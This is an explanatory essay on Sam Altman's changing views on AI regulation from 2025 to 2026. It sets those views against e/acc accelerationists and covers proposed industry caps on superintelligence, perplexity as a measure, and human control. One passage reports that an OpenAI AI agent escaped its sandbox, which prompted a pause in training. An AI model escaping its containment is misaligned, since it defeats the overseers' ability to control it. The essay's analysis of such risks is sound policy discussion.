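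Verdon had not moved closer to Altman on regulation either. Both men favoured independent audits, but Verdon expected customers to demand them without any government agency. He said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that this would lead the market to select safer systems. Like Andreessen, he feared a "government backed AI cartel".

Verdon gave another long interview in February 2024, Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*. It has chapters on AI regulation, an "AI Bill of Rights" and the biggest threats to e/acc, but no chapter title mentions Altman or OpenAI.

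So Verdon supported OpenAI's survival more than he supported Altman, and he never stopped objecting to a few companies controlling AI. He was only one founder of a loose movement, and other followers may have warmed to Altman more than he did. His own concern lasted at least until April 2026, when he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Their subjects included concentrated power and how open source affects who benefits from AI.

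## Altman on speed and limits, 2025 to 2026

Altman moved towards e/acc's position on regulation in 2025 and partly back in 2026. In May 2025 he told the US Senate that requiring government approval before releasing an AI model would be "disastrous", although he had proposed such a requirement two years earlier. By December 2026 he wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far their models surpass people and how fast AI improves itself. He asked for this on a podcast run by the firm that Andreessen co-founded, where he also called himself an accelerationist.

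### The Senate testimony of May 2025

Altman testified beside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave at a Senate hearing about keeping America ahead of China. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set standards for AI. "I don't think we need it," Altman answered. "It can be helpful." He later asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". These quotations come from Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, which mixes them with satirical paraphrase.

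Accounts differ on what Altman called disastrous. According to one summary that Mowshowitz quotes, he rejected any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, describes it as a requirement for government approval. Wildeford's version fits better with Altman's other answers, since he could oppose government approval and still favour testing. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, he told Senator John Hickenlooper that OpenAI already used independent safety evaluations. So he still supported testing in 2025, but he wanted the company to decide whether to release a model that failed. His 2023 licensing plan would have let an agency block it.

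Altman said that "of course there need to be some guardrails," and he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. But none of the quotations Mowshowitz collected includes a rule that could have kept a model off the market.

Senator Brian Shatz asked whether having no rules at all would work. Altman said that some policy was good, but that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had grown more afraid of regulation going too far. He didn't say what he had learned, but his other answers suggest two possibilities. He said American companies had to be "competitive globally", and in Mowshowitz's paraphrase he complained that OpenAI's releases took longer in the European Union. He had already raised the first concern in 2023, when he warned that an agency might let China get ahead but asked for licences anyway.

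Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, no longer trusted him. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) wrote that Altman "sang an entirely different tune" and was now resisting regulation. Marcus said he had believed Altman at the first hearing, "but I probably shouldn't have". He pointed out that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for rules, and that Altman had told senators he owned no equity in OpenAI but had held an indirect stake through Y Combinator. Both facts weaken the case that Altman's 2023 proposal was disinterested, which had rested partly on Marcus's impression that he was sincere.

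Mowshowitz saw the testimony as completing Altman's pivot to "opposing all meaningful regulation". His main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington, where a new administration cared more about building AI than restraining it. This explains the timing better than Altman's own account does, but it doesn't show which of the two positions Altman believed. If he was adapting to his audience, he may not have believed either very firmly.

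Altman had come to share e/acc's opposition to licensing. Andreessen's firm had taken a similar position a year earlier in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. E/acc's founders opposed licences because they distrusted any central authority over AI, including a dominant company, whereas Altman cited America's lead over China and the legal certainty OpenAI needed. His argument would have supported a policy that left OpenAI dominant equally well.

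### How speed became the problem

At the 2025 hearing, Altman already said that AI differed from earlier technological revolutions in "the potential speed" of the change. He proposed the same remedy as in 2023, which was to "put tools in the hands of people early" so that society could adapt as the technology developed. This works only if people have time to respond to one model before the next arrives, and during 2026 Altman stopped assuming they would have that time.

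His first public worry that year was about who would control AI. In August, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that he feared a few powerful companies would dominate AI. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Part of it was about pacing recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same.

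A week later Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published a plan for slowing AI development. Altman replied on Twitter, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The blogger Manton Reece, who quoted the reply in *Pacing the frontier* (2026), wrote that it "feels big" because the two men agree on so little. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman also said safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved.

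OpenAI had a recent failure of its own to think about. That month it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed computer environment meant to contain it. By early October people at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, were discussing a limit on how intelligent models may become, as Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*

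Some writers argued that slowing down was compatible with accelerationism. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) summarized this as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On this view, a disaster would delay the technology for longer than a pause would. Altman made a different argument that autumn. He was prepared to give up some speed permanently if people could not otherwise stay in control.

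### The essay of 30 November 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued that keeping people in control was both the reason to go on building AI and the reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Altman and Brockman still thought it imperative to build smarter AI, and praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

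They proposed two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes, because even if developers succeed in giving an AI the right goals, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted by Reece in *Today's AI safety posts*, 2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold.

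In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. They wanted every leading developer to make the same commitment, because otherwise a cautious company falls behind. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". If only one company stops, it loses customers, and somebody less careful releases the dangerous model a few months later anyway.

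The essay gives no number for the first limit and no timetable. Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that did not. The educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the essay a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes what OpenAI had bound itself to do at the time, but it is less fair to the second principle, which would be demanding if enforced because it covers the development of a model as well as its release.

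The lack of a named enforcer matters most for judging whether Altman had changed his mind again. If the companies decide among themselves whether the safeguards are good enough, this position is consistent with the one he took in May 2025. If a government agency decides, he is asking for something very like the approval he had called disastrous. He may have wanted governments involved, since he had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. But the gap was already there in May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the public should oversee the most powerful systems, and admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism".

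### Measuring intelligence by perplexity

Limiting intelligence requires a way to measure it. A week before the essay, Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a metric that all companies could share, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores. Altman and Brockman adopted the idea, calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

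Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text. Before each word of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be parts of words.) Let p₁, p₂, … p_N be the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would be set as a minimum perplexity. Companies might agree, for example, not to train any model to a perplexity below 3 on a particular collection of text until they have demonstrated certain safeguards.

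The measure gives a single number that a developer can track during training, stopping before the model crosses a limit. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and counts words in the same way, and a model that has already seen the text will score better than it should. Language models also already predict text better than people do, so the scale has no useful mark for human ability, which is a problem for a limit defined relative to people.

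A larger problem is that a model can become more capable without predicting text any better. Pachocki himself describes how OpenAI's later training methods unlocked existing models' ability to reason step by step. In the interview he gave a week after the essay, Altman described another route, in which swarms of AI agents work on one problem. He called this a new dimension of progress and said ten thousand agents could cooperate in ways no human team can. Two companies whose models have the same perplexity score could therefore have systems of very different power. Altman and Brockman partly allowed for this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, which relates more directly to the danger but is much harder to express as a number.

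### The a16z interview

The interview appeared on 6 December on The a16z Show, Andreessen Horowitz's podcast. The interviewers were Erik Torenberg and Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm with Andreessen. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman told them he was a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and that supporting a cap was "a regretful conclusion". He was not confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and he thought "common limits about how fast and how far" it goes would be necessary.

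In November 2023 Altman publicly favoured licences but resisted the accelerationist label. Now he accepted the label while asking for limits. He was describing his temperament, much as he had when he told Beff Jezos "you cannot outaccelerate me", and he mentioned it to explain why he did not welcome his own conclusion.

The Chinese news site iFeng's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a long translation of the interview, gives the argument in more detail. Altman's central point was that machines advance faster than people and institutions change. OpenAI had published its perplexity scores so the public could see how quickly models were improving. But he thought information alone would not be enough once models were much smarter than people, because nobody could judge what the models could do. He therefore wanted to control the gap between machines and people. The cap could rise if machines became better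 at explaining difficult things to people, or if biology or brain implants made people more capable.

The example was encryption. Horowitz pointed out that much of it has never been mathematically proven secure and is safe because no human has found a way to break it. Replacing it with something stronger would be a benefit, provided that AI doesn't break the old systems first. Altman did not expect an imminent collapse, but thought the work so large that it should begin at once. The difficulty is that researchers often have to look for attacks to test a new defence, and some of those attacks also work against older systems.

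One of the hosts said that they were accelerationists too, but that people had always had time to deal with the drawbacks of a new technology, and now they did not. Altman asked whether Horowitz would like the pace to be slower, and Horowitz, who co-wrote *The Little Tech Agenda*, said he was worried about it. But he did not endorse the cap. He said no company could stop alone and asked how Altman would get every laboratory in the world to agree. Altman answered that OpenAI was talking to the others and that he was fairly optimistic, because many people shared Horowitz's feeling.

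Reece had concluded from the November posts that Amodei worried about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worried about how much smarter than people it becomes. That distinction is harder to draw after the interview, in which Altman asked for limits on both.

### What e/acc would object to

No reply from Beff Jezos, bayeslord or Andreessen to the essay or the interview can be found. Their earlier arguments make it fairly clear what they would dislike.

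A limit that the largest AI companies agree on among themselves looks like the cartel that Andreessen and Verdon warned about in 2023, because those companies would choose the measure and the threshold, and a challenger would have to accept both. Dave Karpf, who is on the opposite side of politics, has a similar suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei had called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. Karpf wants governments to regulate the companies, whereas e/acc supporters would rely on more competitors.

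Beff Jezos's complaint that regulators rely on models too simple for the economy also applies to the cap, because a single score for intelligence is a very simple model. Andreessen's complaint that delay causes deaths applies to the cap too.

Altman's argument about time is a serious answer to e/acc's argument about markets. E/acc supporters expect competition to expose and eliminate harmful products, but that requires people to notice the harm, complain or sue, and buy something else. If AI improves itself several times during that process, people will still be judging a system that its makers have already replaced. An accelerationist could reply that defenders can use AI to work at the same speed, but AI would not help much with replacing the encryption in millions of devices or persuading a legislature to act.

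The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had proposed that companies release a model to the public before using it for recursive self-improvement, an idea closer to e/acc's thinking. Like the wide release that bayeslord favored in 2023, Patel's rule would prevent a company from secretly getting several generations ahead. Altman shared that aim but wasn't sure the rule would work, and he considered common limits more important. Patel's rule and common limits are compatible, although a public release also gives attackers the model sooner.

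The deepest disagreement is about whether people need to stay in control. Altman regards human control as the purpose of the whole scheme. In a New York Times interview in November, he said he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", although they differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes in *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. Anyone who shares Beff Jezos's post-humanism has little reason to keep AI within human understanding, whatever the measure. A supporter like Garry Tan, who joined e/acc for the sake of human abundance, would have to take Altman's argument more seriously.

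### Open weights

E/acc supporters count open-weight models as acceleration, but in a July 2026 dispute Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, called them decelerationist. A possible argument for his claim is that free models take away the revenue that pays for training better ones. The remark was Ball's and does not establish Altman's position.

When asked about open source in the December interview, Altman said, in iFeng's translation, that power must not be concentrated in one model, company or person, and that society therefore needs several leading AI companies, with open source as part of the mix. He thought access to computing power and models mattered more. This position is more favorable to open source than Ball's remark, but well short of e/acc's view that open models are the main protection against concentrated power. Open-weight models also pose a practical problem for Altman's cap,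 because nobody could withdraw one that turned out to exceed it.
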